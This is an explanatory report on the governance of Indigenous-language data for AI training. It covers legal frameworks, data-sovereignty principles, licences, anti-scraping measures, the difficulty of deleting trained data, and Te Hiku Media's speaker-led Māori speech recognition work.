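| 19 | States must consult peoples, in order to obtain their consent, before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them |
| 31 | Peoples may control and protect their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property over it |

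Articles 13 and 31 deal most directly with languages and stories, but neither mentions free, prior and informed consent. No article requires a company to get consent before training a model. A people would have to argue that its stories are cultural heritage, that control includes the right to refuse, and that copying them for training counts as taking them. This argument is good for an archive of ceremonial songs but weaker for Inuktitut weather reports. Article 19 applies more clearly to a government that wants to let AI companies train on copyrighted text, since such a law would also cover Indigenous authors.

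The Declaration is not a treaty and does not bind companies. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 also requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples, and it binds the two dozen or so countries that have ratified it, including Norway, Mexico and Brazil. Canada, New Zealand and the United States have not ratified it.

Canada has gone further than most countries by passing a federal law in 2021 that commits the government to bring its laws into line with the Declaration. British Columbia had passed its own law in 2019. The province's Court of Appeal relied on that law in late 2025 when it found that the online system for registering mineral claims conflicted with it, according to Global News' *B.C. government asks Canada Supreme Court to adjourn DRIPA case* (2026). Waters (2026) reports in *B.C.’s DRIPA drama, explained* that the premier's attempts to change the law then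 caused outrage. A new Conservative provincial government now plans to repeal British Columbia's law. It has asked the Supreme Court of Canada to put off the province's appeal because repeal would make the issues moot, Powless (2026) reports in *B.C. asks High Court to delay hearing DRIPA case until after spring*.

The case is about mining, but the law firm Bennett Jones expects that it could reshape the Declaration's role in Canadian law generally (*Supreme Court to Hear Landmark Case Involving Mineral Rights and Licensing Regimes*, 2026). If the appeal lapses, it will stay unclear for longer how far Canadian courts would enforce the Declaration's articles on language and heritage.

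### OCAP

First Nations in Canada had written more specific rules for data well before the Declaration. A committee overseeing a health survey drew up the OCAP principles in 1998, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains each of them. Take a university archive with recordings of Cree elders:

- **Ownership.** The First Nation owns the information in the recordings collectively, as a person owns their personal information.
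- **Control.** It can decide what happens at every stage of a project, which would include whether anyone trains a model.
- **Access.** Its members can get the recordings wherever they are, and it decides who else can.
- **Possession.** It physically holds the data, for example on its own server.

Possession of the data probably matters most for AI, because a developer can't train on files it has never had. Formal ownership does little to prevent training once copies are on a public website.

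The Centre argues that no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information, and that this is largely why First Nations needed OCAP. It registered "OCAP" as a trademark after finding that researchers were misrepresenting the principles, so it can act more easily against misuse of the name than against misuse of the data.

OCAP applies only to First Nations, so it does not cover Inuktitut or Māori, and each First Nation may interpret it differently.

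### CARE and FAIR

The CARE principles are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. Indigenous and allied researchers drafted them at a 2018 workshop in Botswana, after comparing existing principles from Indigenous and mainstream organisations (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020, *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*). "Collective benefit" means the people should gain from the data, for example through a spelling checker for their schools. "Authority to control" means they set the rules, even for data that others hold. "Responsibility" requires those who work with the data to build respectful relationships and invest in the people's own skills and language. "Ethics" means reducing harm and considering future uses, and the people judge what counts as harm.

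Carroll and colleagues want projects to meet all four CARE principles, so a developer could not make up for failing to ask permission by giving the community a free app. The principles could still conflict if a community turned down a tool that would help many of its members. Since the community judges the benefits and harms, its refusal would presumably stand. The "authority to control" principle therefore largely determines whether a project can use the data, but CARE does not specify who exercises that authority.

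CARE was a response to FAIR, a set of principles from 2016 for scientific data. FAIR data are findable (a catalogue describes them), accessible (there is a clear way to get them), interoperable (they work with other data) and reusable (their origin and conditions of use are clear). The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* criticises such principles for encouraging data sharing while ignoring history and differences in power. A Quechua dictionary could meet all the FAIR principles even if a linguist had compiled it against the speakers' wishes.

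The two sets of principles conflict less than this suggests. Brown, West and colleagues (2026), in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, point out that FAIR data need not be open, as long as the conditions of access are clear. They also report that New Zealand's universities have no way to track the Māori data they hold. Māori can't govern recordings they don't know exist, so a good catalogue is useful to them even if every recording in it requires permission to access.

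The OCAP, CARE and FAIR principles become legally binding only when someone puts them into a contract, a funder's conditions or a people's own legislation. Some First Nations have passed privacy laws. A company that scrapes a website without signing anything can usually ignore all three sets of principles.

### What copyright law covers

Copyright binds companies, but it gives rights to authors and publishers for a limited time, after which nobody can refuse the use of a work. In the United States, anyone may now train a model on books published there before 1931, including those containing stories that anthropologists and missionaries wrote down. The storytellers often had no copyright even when the books were new.

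The owner of a newer text is often a church or a university. The owner can refuse permission, as the Jehovah's Witnesses did for JW300, or agree to a use that the speakers oppose.

The European Union has the clearest rules on text and data mining, which means copying works so that software can analyse them. Under a 2019 directive, universities and libraries may do this for scientific research with anything they can lawfully access, and copyright owners can't opt out. Companies may do it too, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online text, the reservation must be in a form that software can read. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. In principle, an Inari Sámi novelist in Finland can therefore keep a book out of a company's training data, but the Sámi Parliament can't reserve the right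 for the language as a whole. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled that the text and data mining exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. If higher courts agree, models that reproduce Bible verses word for word could also fall outside the exception.

American courts decide fair use case by case. In June 2025 one federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Another judge ruled for Meta but thought that training would often be illegal where it harmed the market for the originals. The publisher of a small dictionary might have a strong case for market harm, because a free chatbot could replace the dictionary. But lawsuits are expensive, and an owner who didn't register the work before the copying generally can't claim legal fees or statutory damages.

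Canada has not settled how copyright applies to AI training. Its national AI strategy of June 2026 did not mention copyright, and news outlets are suing OpenAI in Ontario, according to Karadeglija's *News, cultural groups want clarity on copyright after Ottawa releases AI strategy* (2026). Publishers and artists want the government to promise that it won't create an exemption for AI training. The government's answer so far is "stay tuned," according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026). A win for the publishers would help Indigenous authors and media companies, but it would also strengthen the churches and universities that own Indigenous-language texts.

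As of 2025, New Zealand allowed fair dealing for research but had no copyright exception for text and data mining. Its Māori Language Act of 2016 calls the language a *taonga*, or treasure, of Māori, which comes close to recognising that a language belongs to a people, but the Act mainly concerns the government's conduct. Brown and colleagues argue that universities should also follow the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, when they handle Māori data, but find few university policies that uphold Māori rights over this data. Neither the Act nor the Treaty would give Māori much protection against a company in California.

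Privacy law gives recordings some protection, since a living person's voice can count as personal data. But the EU's privacy regulation does not cover the dead, whose voices some communities most want to protect.

### What 22 speakers said

Mager and colleagues surveyed 22 Indigenous activists, teachers and community leaders about machine translation of their languages. The respondents came from 12 peoples in the Americas, including Aymara, Maya, Nahua, Quechua and Zapotec. The researchers interviewed a Mixe activist and a Chatino linguist at more length.

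Of the 22 respondents, 17 (77.3%) said their community had no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders. One wrote that nobody has the right to restrict a language's spread. A strong majority thought a translator would be useful, for instance in hospitals and government offices. Nearly all wanted community members involved in the research, but only one said researchers needed official permission.

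Participants were more divided about who should own the data. The community got 29.4% of the answers, the speakers who took part 20.6% and the outside researchers 17%. These figures fit 10, 7 and 6 out of 34 answers from 22 participants, so people could probably choose more than one owner. If so, 10 of the 22 participants (45%) chose the community. One was wary of universities because the community couldn't access recordings held by academics and libraries.

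The 22 people asked also split on whether to release an experimental translator. The published figures, 54.8% for and 45.5% against, add up to more than 100%, but the count was probably 12 to 10. Opponents worried that learners would pick up mistakes. When asked which topics could do damage, most could not name any, but several mentioned religion, including ceremonies and healers' songs.

The survey is too small to represent 12 peoples, let alone all Indigenous peoples, and Mager and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They recruited volunteers online and through existing contacts, which probably favoured people who like technology and trust researchers. The questions were about translation, so someone who welcomed a translator might still object to a company cloning an elder's voice. But the answers are good evidence against assuming Indigenous speakers generally want to keep their languages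 to themselves.

### The case for open use

Supporters of open use point out that published text is public. They argue that nobody needs permission to learn Cree from a website, and that a model also learns patterns from what it processes. The best reply is that people who publish a text expect readers, and a reader can't produce a million pages a day or speak in the author's voice. This is a strong objection to voice cloning and to models that reproduce their sources, but a much weaker one to a language identifier, which learns little more than which letters go together and doesn't compete with anybody's work.

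Leaving a language out also hurts speakers who want tools in it. If a community's leaders refuse, a patient who speaks only Quechua may have no translator at the hospital. Supporters of community control reply that refusing one developer doesn't mean refusing all technology, and that Te Hiku Media builds Māori speech software itself. But Māori have broadcasters, engineers and many thousands of speakers. A people with 300 speakers can still reasonably turn down a large company, but it should know that it may then get no tool for decades.

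A third worry is that strict permission rules would stop small open-source projects while large companies pay lawyers or ignore the rules. The Algonquian dictionary project's ban on scraping already keeps out careful researchers. Still, small projects usually involve few languages. If an agreement took 50 hours per language, a student working on one language would need little more than a working week. A company covering 1,000 languages would need 50,000 hours, or about 28 people for a year, which Meta or Google could easily afford. The rules would most burden volunteers who want to cover hundreds of languages, but they could start with the communities that agree.

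### The case for community control

The argument for Indigenous control of data starts with past research. The First Nations Information Governance Centre cites a 1990s diabetes study of the Havasupai, a tribe in Arizona. Scientists later used the tribe's blood samples to study schizophrenia and ancient migration, which the donors said they had never agreed to. In 2010 the scientists' university paid $700,000 and returned the samples. The donors had agreed to one use and got another, and most people whose words are in a web crawl are in the same position. This is true even though defenders of open data can fairly reply that today's developers were not involved in the Havasupai case and that text differs from blood.

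Communities also object that the profits go elsewhere. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in a large international AI project, especially those with ties to Africa and South-East Asia, warned that fully open data could invite exploitation. The values it proposes include a right for communities to share in the money made from their language. The best reply is that there is often no money to share, since a translation tool for 500 people would almost certainly lose money. But a company may still gain from advertising that it supports 1,000 languages, and a community might end up paying for a product built from its own recordings. Promising the community free access would cost the company very little and meet much of this objection.

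The case for seeking a community's consent is stronger for sacred and restricted material. A developer who can't read the language doesn't know which song belongs to a healer, so somebody from the community has to sort the texts, and the developer has to ask for that help. An open-data supporter might answer that such material is a small part of most corpora, so developers could remove it and use the rest, but they would need the texts sorted before they could remove it.

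The hardest argument to answer against relying on individual consent is that one person's consent can expose everyone else who speaks the language. Mager and colleagues report that some communities rely on their language to keep assemblies and strategy private. If a few speakers sell enough recordings to build good translation software, outsiders can use it to understand what everyone else says. Outsiders could already learn the language, but that takes years, while software can translate thousands of messages in an afternoon. Individual consent forms can't deal with this because most of the people affected never see one.

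The case for asking the community for consent seems strongest for voice recordings, restricted stories and tools that let outsiders listen in on speakers. For ordinary published prose used in a spelling checker or a language identifier, it seems enough to respect the author's wishes and correct mistakes when speakers report them.

### Disagreement, borders and missing authorities

Members of a community often disagree about how their language may be used. Mager and colleagues mention the controversy over a Hopi dictionary published in Arizona in 1998. Hopi speakers had worked on it for years, and one of its editors was Hopi, but tribal officials objected to selling the language to outsiders.

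Requiring every community that speaks a language to agree would block nearly all use of its data. If a language has ten communities and each has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all ten will agree only 11% of the time. Letting any one community agree for all is no better, because a developer would keep asking until one said yes. It makes more sense to let each community decide about its own texts and recordings. But a model trained on one village's stories will also work to some extent on its neighbours' conversations, so a developer should consult more widely before releasing a model than before collecting the data.

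It is harder to establish who can consent when a language's speakers live in more than one country. South Sámi speakers live in both Norway and Sweden, each of which has its own Sámi parliament. Article 36 of the Declaration gives divided peoples the right to cooperate across borders but provides no way to reach joint decisions. Smart and colleagues describe how a colonial border split Hausa speakers between Nigeria and Niger. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, and no organisation could plausibly consent for all of them. Paraguay's government might claim to speak for Guaraní, since most Paraguayans use it, but relying on its consent would give the Indigenous Guarani peoples of Brazil no say.

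Speakers who have moved away may need language technology most, because they seldom hear the language around them. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports education in their own language for children living outside their communities (Article 14) and recognizes each people's right to decide who its members are (Article 33). It doesn't settle whether members who live elsewhere can vote on how the community's archive is used. These speakers can consent to the use of their own writing, but not to the use of a clan's stories.

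Some peoples have no body that could consent to the use of their language's data. Brown and colleagues suggest that authority over Māori data may lie with a tribe, a subtribe or another collective, depending on the data, which is more realistic than looking for one office that speaks for all Māori. Where no such collective exists, a developer can ask the people who wrote or recorded the material for consent, announce the project in the language, and give others a real chance to object. Jernite and colleagues similarly pair consent with contestation, so that people can challenge the use of their data later. An agreement with whichever organisation is willing to sign would not count as the community's consent, because under Article 18 peoples choose their own representatives.

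## Which governance tools exist, and what can each enforce?

A community can enforce conditions on the use of its language data through contracts, but only against people who signed them. Restricting access to the server that holds the data doesn't protect copies already made. If a company already has the data and has signed nothing, the community has little recourse except copyright and privacy law.

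### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that questioned OpenAI about Whisper, wrote its own licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media describes itself as the caretaker of its recordings, not their owner. Under the licence, it manages the data and any tools made from them according to Māori custom, and any benefit goes back to the source of the data.

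The licence is easiest to enforce for a service that Te Hiku runs itself. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes the version for Te Hiku's programming interface (API), which other people's software can use for tasks such as detecting speech. Users must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the API for surveillance or tracking, to build Māori corpora, to mine Māori data, or for anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku runs the model, so users don't need a copy. If a user breaks the agreement, Te Hiku can cut off access at almost no cost, whereas suing a company abroad could cost more than a small broadcaster can afford.

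The ban on anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty is broad, and users may not know in advance what it covers. Te Hiku also calls the text a "living license" that it will change as it sees fit. This lets Te Hiku respond to unforeseen uses, but a developer planning a five-year project would want to know which version will apply.

People who scrape Te Hiku's website have not signed any agreement with it. B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet* cites a 2024 report's claim that New Zealand law cannot protect Te Hiku's Māori database. That is probably too strong, since copyright covers many individual recordings, but the law does not protect a collective claim to the data. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy, and concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities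 themselves.

Other organisations can use the licence if Te Hiku agrees. A New Zealand government lab applies it by default to Māori cultural content, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. The lab puts the licence wording inside each image, report or video so that copies include it. Anyone who opens the file will see the conditions, but a program that prepares training data will usually treat them as ordinary text.

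### Do special licences burden the wrong people?

Wiechetek and colleagues, who build free Sámi language tools, call Te Hiku's approach a good strategy but see two problems with it. Open-source programmers can't practically contact a small team every time they use something, and the large companies that ignored copyright when they harvested the data are unlikely to care about a new licence.

A spelling checker illustrates the first problem. One volunteer adds it to a free word processor, another packages that word processor for a school laptop, and a third translates the menus. If each must write to the language's guardians and wait for an answer, some will leave the language out.

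Te Hiku replies that open-source terms mostly help people who already have the resources to take advantage of them. Most Māori and other Indigenous people may not, so a company with engineers and computing power would profit from the data before they could. On this view, the extra work for outsiders is justified because it keeps the first chance to develop Māori technology with Māori.

This is a reasonable answer to the first problem, at least for recordings, but it doesn't address the second, because a licence cannot recover data that a crawler collected in 2020. Wiechetek and colleagues' criticism is strongest for text that has been online for years and much weaker for an archive that has never been online, since even the largest company has to ask for access to it. A community can also treat tools and data differently, for example by releasing a spelling checker freely while restricting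 recordings of its elders.

### Different terms for local and outside users

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL) reduces the burden on local users by giving them permission in advance. In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, its designers, Okorie and Omino (2025), present it as a fairer alternative to standard open licences. People in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income may use and adapt the data if they credit the source and share their adaptations on the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide whatever benefit the dataset's provider asks for, such as money, access to computers, training or a part in developing the system.

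Tarkowski (2026), in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*, argues that anyone can still get data released under NOODL, and so rejects the objection from some supporters of open data that it would restrict access to a shared resource. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned the analysis, and Mozilla projects had supported the licence's development, but Tarkowski is candid about the licence's weaknesses. By April 2026 only one dataset used NOODL, a collection of speech in Dholuo, which about 5 million people speak in Kenya. Its creators chose the licence in workshops, but the licence does not require them, so another provider could set the benefit without asking any speakers.

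Nobody has yet shown that a provider can enforce the benefit-sharing rule. The provider would first have to find out that a company had trained on the data, and companies seldom publish their sources. The law is also unsettled on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation that its developer must share on the same terms.

The World Bank's list is also a poor guide to who needs protection. Tarkowski notes that Chinese AI companies get the local terms. China is close to the high-income threshold, so a routine update of the list could change that without anybody amending the licence. According to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by the Nairobi research centre CIPIT, the main definition covers people who are both citizens and residents of a developing country. A Kenyan student in London might not qualify, although the definition leaves room for exceptions.

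The list would give the wrong result for Indigenous peoples in rich countries. A Cree developer in Quebec or a Sámi developer in Norway would be treated as an outsider when using data in their own language, while a large company in São Paulo could use Guarani Mbya data on local terms. A people could instead grant free use to its own members wherever they live, but somebody would have to check who is a member.

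*The Esethu Framework* (2025), from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners, introduces a related licence. Tarkowski explains that this licence distinguishes Africa from the rest of the world, which closes the Chinese loophole. The framework's first dataset records native speakers reading aloud in isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages. Neither licence is known to have been enforced.

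### Labels and provenance records

Traditional Knowledge labels are digital tags that communities use to tell users how their material should be treated. Communities create the labels through the organisation Local Contexts and attach them to items in libraries, museums and databases. The Passamaquoddy, whose territory spans the border between Maine and Canada, have labelled the 1890 wax-cylinder recordings of their people in the Library of Congress.

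The labels have no legal force, as Kukutai points out, but they help librarians and researchers who want to act properly and don't know what the community expects. Local Contexts also has ten Biocultural labels for genetic and environmental data. One of them marks material in which several communities have rights, and a similar label would suit a language spoken in several villages.

The programs that turn web pages into training text usually keep the main text and discard what surrounds it, including any label. Even a label that survives has no effect unless the developer has written a program to check for it.

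A provenance record contains more detail than a label. For a recorded story, it might name the village, the speaker's family, the linguist, the date and the uses the family agreed to. The engineering association IEEE has drawn up a recommended practice, IEEE 2890, for describing and disclosing the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. If archives all use the same fields, they can understand each other's records. The practice is voluntary, so developers can ignore it unless a funder or a contract requires it.

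These records are most useful inside institutions. Brown and colleagues found that New Zealand's universities cannot track their Māori data, and they want catalogues to show Māori interests and responsibilities as well as technical details. With such records, OpenAI could have told Te Hiku where its Māori audio came from. Adding them to old collections would take a lot of work, and for many recordings nobody now knows the information they require.

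### Data-use agreements and gated access

A data-use agreement is a contract with a named user. One example from New Zealand, Far North District Council's *Tangata Whenua Data Privacy & IP Agreement Template*, covers maps and cultural knowledge and leaves Māori to define the terms for use, ownership, control and access. For language data, an agreement also needs to cover any model trained on the data. A developer who promises only to delete the recordings after two years could indefinitely keep a synthetic voice made from them.

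Such an agreement generally binds only its parties. If a university passes the files to a company, the community can sue the university but may have no contract claim against the company. The community would also struggle to value the damage, because recordings of an elder's voice have no market price. The agreement can help by setting a reasonable sum in advance for each kind of breach. The community also needs to understand what it is signing. One Indigenous institution hired a web designer without realising that its database was at risk.

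Gated access puts a person or a program between the user and the data. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lets data owners review requests before anyone can download a file. Te Hiku does not release its data openly and handles requests for it according to Māori custom.

Gated access controls who can get a dataset from its host, but not what they do with it afterwards. One safeguard is to give each user a slightly different version, for instance with the sentences in a different order, so that a leaked copy can be traced. Planting invented sentences would also work, but it would add to the errors already in a small language's corpus. It is safer to keep the data on the community's own computer and let approved researchers run their programs there and take away the results. A model trained on the data may still reproduce some of it, so somebody has to check what the researchers take away.

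Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that people at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting ground, are considering how to get back data already taken about their land and water and host it on their own land. This would be close to what OCAP means by possession. Getting data back gives a community control over future requests, but it doesn't remove the copies that others hold.

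### Keeping crawlers out

The cheapest measure against scraping is a notice in a website's terms of use. Its legal effect varies by country and often depends on whether the visitor agreed to the terms, but crawlers collect pages without accepting them.

A robots.txt file, kept at a fixed address on a website, lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages, but it can't block a crawler that ignores it. The publisher of an online dictionary can use it to ask Common Crawl's crawler to stay out while still allowing search engines, so that learners can find the dictionary.

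In the European Union, copyright owners can refuse commercial text and data mining through a machine-readable reservation, and robots.txt may count as one. Developers of general-purpose models who sign the EU's 2025 code of practice commit to obeying robots.txt. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

Technical blocks stop some crawlers. A website can refuse known crawlers by name, limit how many pages each internet address may fetch, or require a login. Suppose a dictionary has 20,000 pages and allows each address 100 an hour. Learners would not notice the limit. A scraper would need 200 hours to copy the dictionary from one address, but only one hour if it rented 200 addresses. The limit therefore keeps out students with a simple script but only slows down a company determined to get the data.

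### Why deletion is hard

Deleting a dataset is simple in principle. The holder erases the files and backups and tells anyone who received a copy to do the same. But this doesn't undo the changes the text has already made to the internal numbers, or weights, of a model trained on it.

Training changes the weights in many small steps. Let *w* be the weights before a step, *x* the text used in it, *g*(*w*, *x*) the direction in which the model's error on that text grows fastest, and *η* a small number that sets the size of the step. The new weights are

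*w* − *η* *g*(*w*, *x*).

Suppose a developer used an elder's story in step 1,000 of a model's training. Subtracting that step's change later would not remove the story's influence, because every later step started from weights the story had already altered. The developer would have to go back to a copy of the model saved before step 1,000 and repeat the rest of the training without the story. If the story came early in training, the developer would have to repeat almost the whole run.

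Developers can reduce the retraining needed after a deletion by training separate models on separate parts of the data, so that the deletion affects only one of them. But small languages rely on what a model learns from other languages, so splitting the data would probably hurt them most. "Unlearning" methods, which train the finished model to stop producing certain material, require less computation. In experiments, however, researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten text with a little further training.

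A company that runs a model only on its own servers can still retrain or withdraw it. Once it has published the weights, it can take down its own copy, but not the copies that others have downloaded or the models they have made from them.

Regulators have occasionally forced a company to delete models. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos. The Commission argued that Everalbum had misled its customers. A community whose dictionary a company scraped would need a different legal argument, because it was never a customer. Anthropic's 2025 settlement with book authors required it to pay $1.5 billion and destroy pirated files, but not to destroy any models.

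A community can still demand that a developer list the recordings it used, delete the dataset, stop distributing a synthetic voice and stop describing the work as a collaboration. It can also ask for payment, or for copies of any transcripts the developer made. The most useful demand is probably that the developer leave the data out of its next model, because companies replace their main models so often that the old one may matter little within a year or two. However, people can keep using a published voice for as long as they like.

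### The guidance of June 2026

Pine, the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project advise both sides in their June 2026 statement. Its contributors include Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku Media and Marie-Odile Junker, who directs the Algonquian dictionary project, so the advice draws on two of the best-documented disputes.

They advise communities not to rush into AI partnerships and to decide first what they want the technology for. The Council has a separate checklist for this, *Check Before You Tech*. They also advise communities to vet every request for data and make sure that their members know what they risk by giving up control.

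The advice to companies is stricter. The community's collaborators should own all the data and models and decide how anyone uses synthetic speech. Companies should give access only by permission and release nothing as open source without clear consent from a community language authority. They should also seek consent throughout a project, including before deploying or distributing a model, and support better anti-scraping software.

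A community could fully own a speech recogniser built only for its language. For a model trained on 1,000 languages, which the communities can't each own outright, a company could keep the shared model and give each community a small add-on trained only on its language. Under continued consent, a community can withdraw its consent at any time, but the company can no longer act on a withdrawal after an open release.

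The statement ends with ten questions for technology companies:

| Subject | What to ask the company |
|---|---|
| Intent and consent | What is the technology for, and how will you get consent before and after building it? |
| Data sources | Where did your existing data come from, and did both the copyright holders and the communities agree? |
| Consultation | What are your rules for sourcing data and publishing models in Indigenous languages? |
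| Principles | How do your policies fit with OCAP, FAIR and CARE? |
| Engagement | Are you building a long-term relationship or running a short project? |
| Performance | Do qualified speakers test the model before release, with their community's authority? |
| Risk | Who decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks? |
| Harm | How do you keep bad models from being released, and what do you do when a community objects? |
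| Benefits | Do you pay communities adequately and share what you gain? |
| Track record | What have you done for Indigenous languages since 2019, and why? |

A community with little time could start by asking a company about its data sources and its model's performance. The company can support those answers with a list of recordings or test results, which is harder to do for claims about its intentions. No company has to answer, and OpenAI seems to have ignored similar questions from Te Hiku. Companies have more reason to answer when the community has something they still need, such as unpublished recordings or speakers who can test a model.

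### Data commons

In a data commons, a community decides together how others may access and use its data, and gets a share of the benefits. For example, several villages might pool their recordings and elect a board to answer requests. The board would still need agreements and a secure server to enforce its decisions.

UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a New York research group, are promoting the idea for Indigenous languages. They held a meeting in New York on 22 September 2026 with Indigenous leaders, companies and researchers, and UNESCO published the non-binding conclusions on 21 October. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), participants called for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of designing a system.

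The practical part is an incubator for five or six Indigenous-led projects, for which The GovLab invited applications in July 2026. Participants get six months of workshops and mentoring, then present their proposals to possible funders, according to The Living Library's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*. Even a team with an excellent proposal could therefore finish without the money to run a commons.

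Microsoft's involvement could bring technical help, but the company also develops AI and has an interest in getting language data. Jernite and colleagues, who in 2022 proposed an international organisation to manage language data, cite research warning that those who write AI standards tend to put their own interests first. Speakers at a GovLab webinar raised a related concern, that a single governance model for everyone would become a means of pressure from above (Verhulst, Harris and colleagues, *Navigating Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of AI*). The incubator can avoid this if each project sets its own rules, including a rule that Microsoft gets no data.

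### The tools compared

In this table, "none known" means that there seems to be no public case involving Indigenous-language data and AI.

| Tool | What it prevents | What it only discourages | Recorded enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga licence | Use of Te Hiku's API without a signed agreement | Scraping by people who have signed nothing | None known in court |
| NOODL and Esethu licences | Little without a gate or a lawsuit | Outside companies taking data and giving nothing back | None known |
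| Labels and provenance records | Nothing | Careless use by archives and researchers | None; they have no legal force |
| Data-use agreements | Misuse by signatories, if the community can afford to sue | Use by third parties who get a copy | None known |
| Gated access | Downloads by people the community refuses | Copying after an approved download | Te Hiku turned down several companies |
| Notices and robots.txt | Nothing technically, though they can support a legal claim | Crawling by developers who respect them | Masakhane stopped using JW300 after the publisher refused permission |
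| Technical blocks | Scraping by simple bots | Scraping through many addresses | None known in court |
| Deletion demands | Further use of files, if the holder complies | Use of published models | Algonquian groups demanded deletion; the outcome is not public |
| June 2026 guidance | Nothing | Partnerships without proper consent | None; it is advice |
| Data commons | Whatever its agreements and gates prevent | Separate deals with individual members | None known; the incubator is new |

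## Does collecting data with speakers give better data and models?

Some developers collect language data by first asking speakers for permission, paying at least some of them and having them check the result. This has produced recordings and texts that no web crawler could have found, and speakers have caught mistakes that automatic scores did not reveal. It is harder to show that an hour of speech collected this way trains a better model than an hour from the web, because the projects also differ in skill, subject matter and funding.

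### Ten days of Māori speech

In 2016 Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that questioned OpenAI about Whisper, set out to interview native speakers in their 90s and publish the recordings with transcripts for learners. Few people knew Māori well enough to transcribe the recordings, and speech recognition software must be trained on speech that has already been transcribed. Te Hiku therefore asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, which many learners can do even if they can't transcribe a recording.

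The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how the campaign's organisers contacted every Māori community group they could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the one that sent in the most recordings. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. The average was about seven minutes per person, but one educator recorded 4,000 phrases, or roughly six hours at the average recording length.

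The prize works out at $16 per hour of speech, so most people gave their time for free. Te Hiku had told them that they still owned their audio and that Te Hiku would act as its guardian. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it. Nobody has tested that, but a large company would have had trouble getting people to believe the same promise.

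Te Hiku used the learners' recorded readings to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla, and its first recogniser was 86% accurate. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that Te Hiku then used the recogniser to speed up the transcription of its archived interviews with native-speaking elders, for use as training data. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues) explains that, for the later models, one person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript.

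Researchers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate. If the correct transcript has *N* words and the recogniser gets *S* of them wrong, leaves out *D* and adds *I* that nobody said, the rate is

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

Leoni and colleagues report that Te Hiku's error rate fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. Te Hiku also changed the model's design, so the extra data was not the only cause. The 27% error rate and the earlier figure of 86% accuracy both seem to describe the first model but don't match, so they probably come from different tests. The type of speech tested affects accuracy, since prepared sentences are easier to transcribe than conversation.

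Te Hiku's speech recogniser is less accurate when people mix Māori and English. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* gives its accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for mixed speech. NVIDIA makes the software and chips that Te Hiku used.

### The dialect that a better score broke

In the far north of New Zealand, native speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like "hakarongo". The spelling stays the same, and Te Hiku's early models handled this well. Leoni and colleagues describe a later version that had a lower overall error rate but began writing *whakamua*, "forward", as *haka mua*, which is gibberish because *haka* means "dance".

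Te Hiku's language specialists noticed this when they read the output, and the team held the model back. The engineers suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, because English nearly always spells the sound *h* as *h*. They added about 90 hours of Māori that people around the country had contributed, with many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic data that switched between the two languages. The fault went away and the error rate fell further. Because the team added both at once, nobody can tell which fixed the fault.

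The same version had begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can start a sentence. The specialists were willing to release it with that fault because either word could be grammatical. A wrong *ko* and a broken *whakamua* would count about the same in an error rate.

This is good evidence that speakers can improve a model, since an engineer who watched only the error rate would have released the faulty version. Specialists hired by a company could also have caught the fault, but they can usually only advise. Te Hiku, which belongs to the tribes whose dialect the model got wrong, treated the fault as a reason not to release it.

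### Is Te Hiku's recogniser better than Whisper?

Duncan and colleagues describe Te Taumata, the test Te Hiku built for its recogniser. It has 4,835 sentences from 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930, and a part where people switch between Māori and English, as they often do at community meetings. The Māori section of FLEURS, the public test that OpenAI used for Whisper, has only 421 different sentences. It seems to have four readers, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly. The text also has beginners' mistakes, such as translating "heavy" traffic with *taumaha*, which describes something physically or emotionally heavy.

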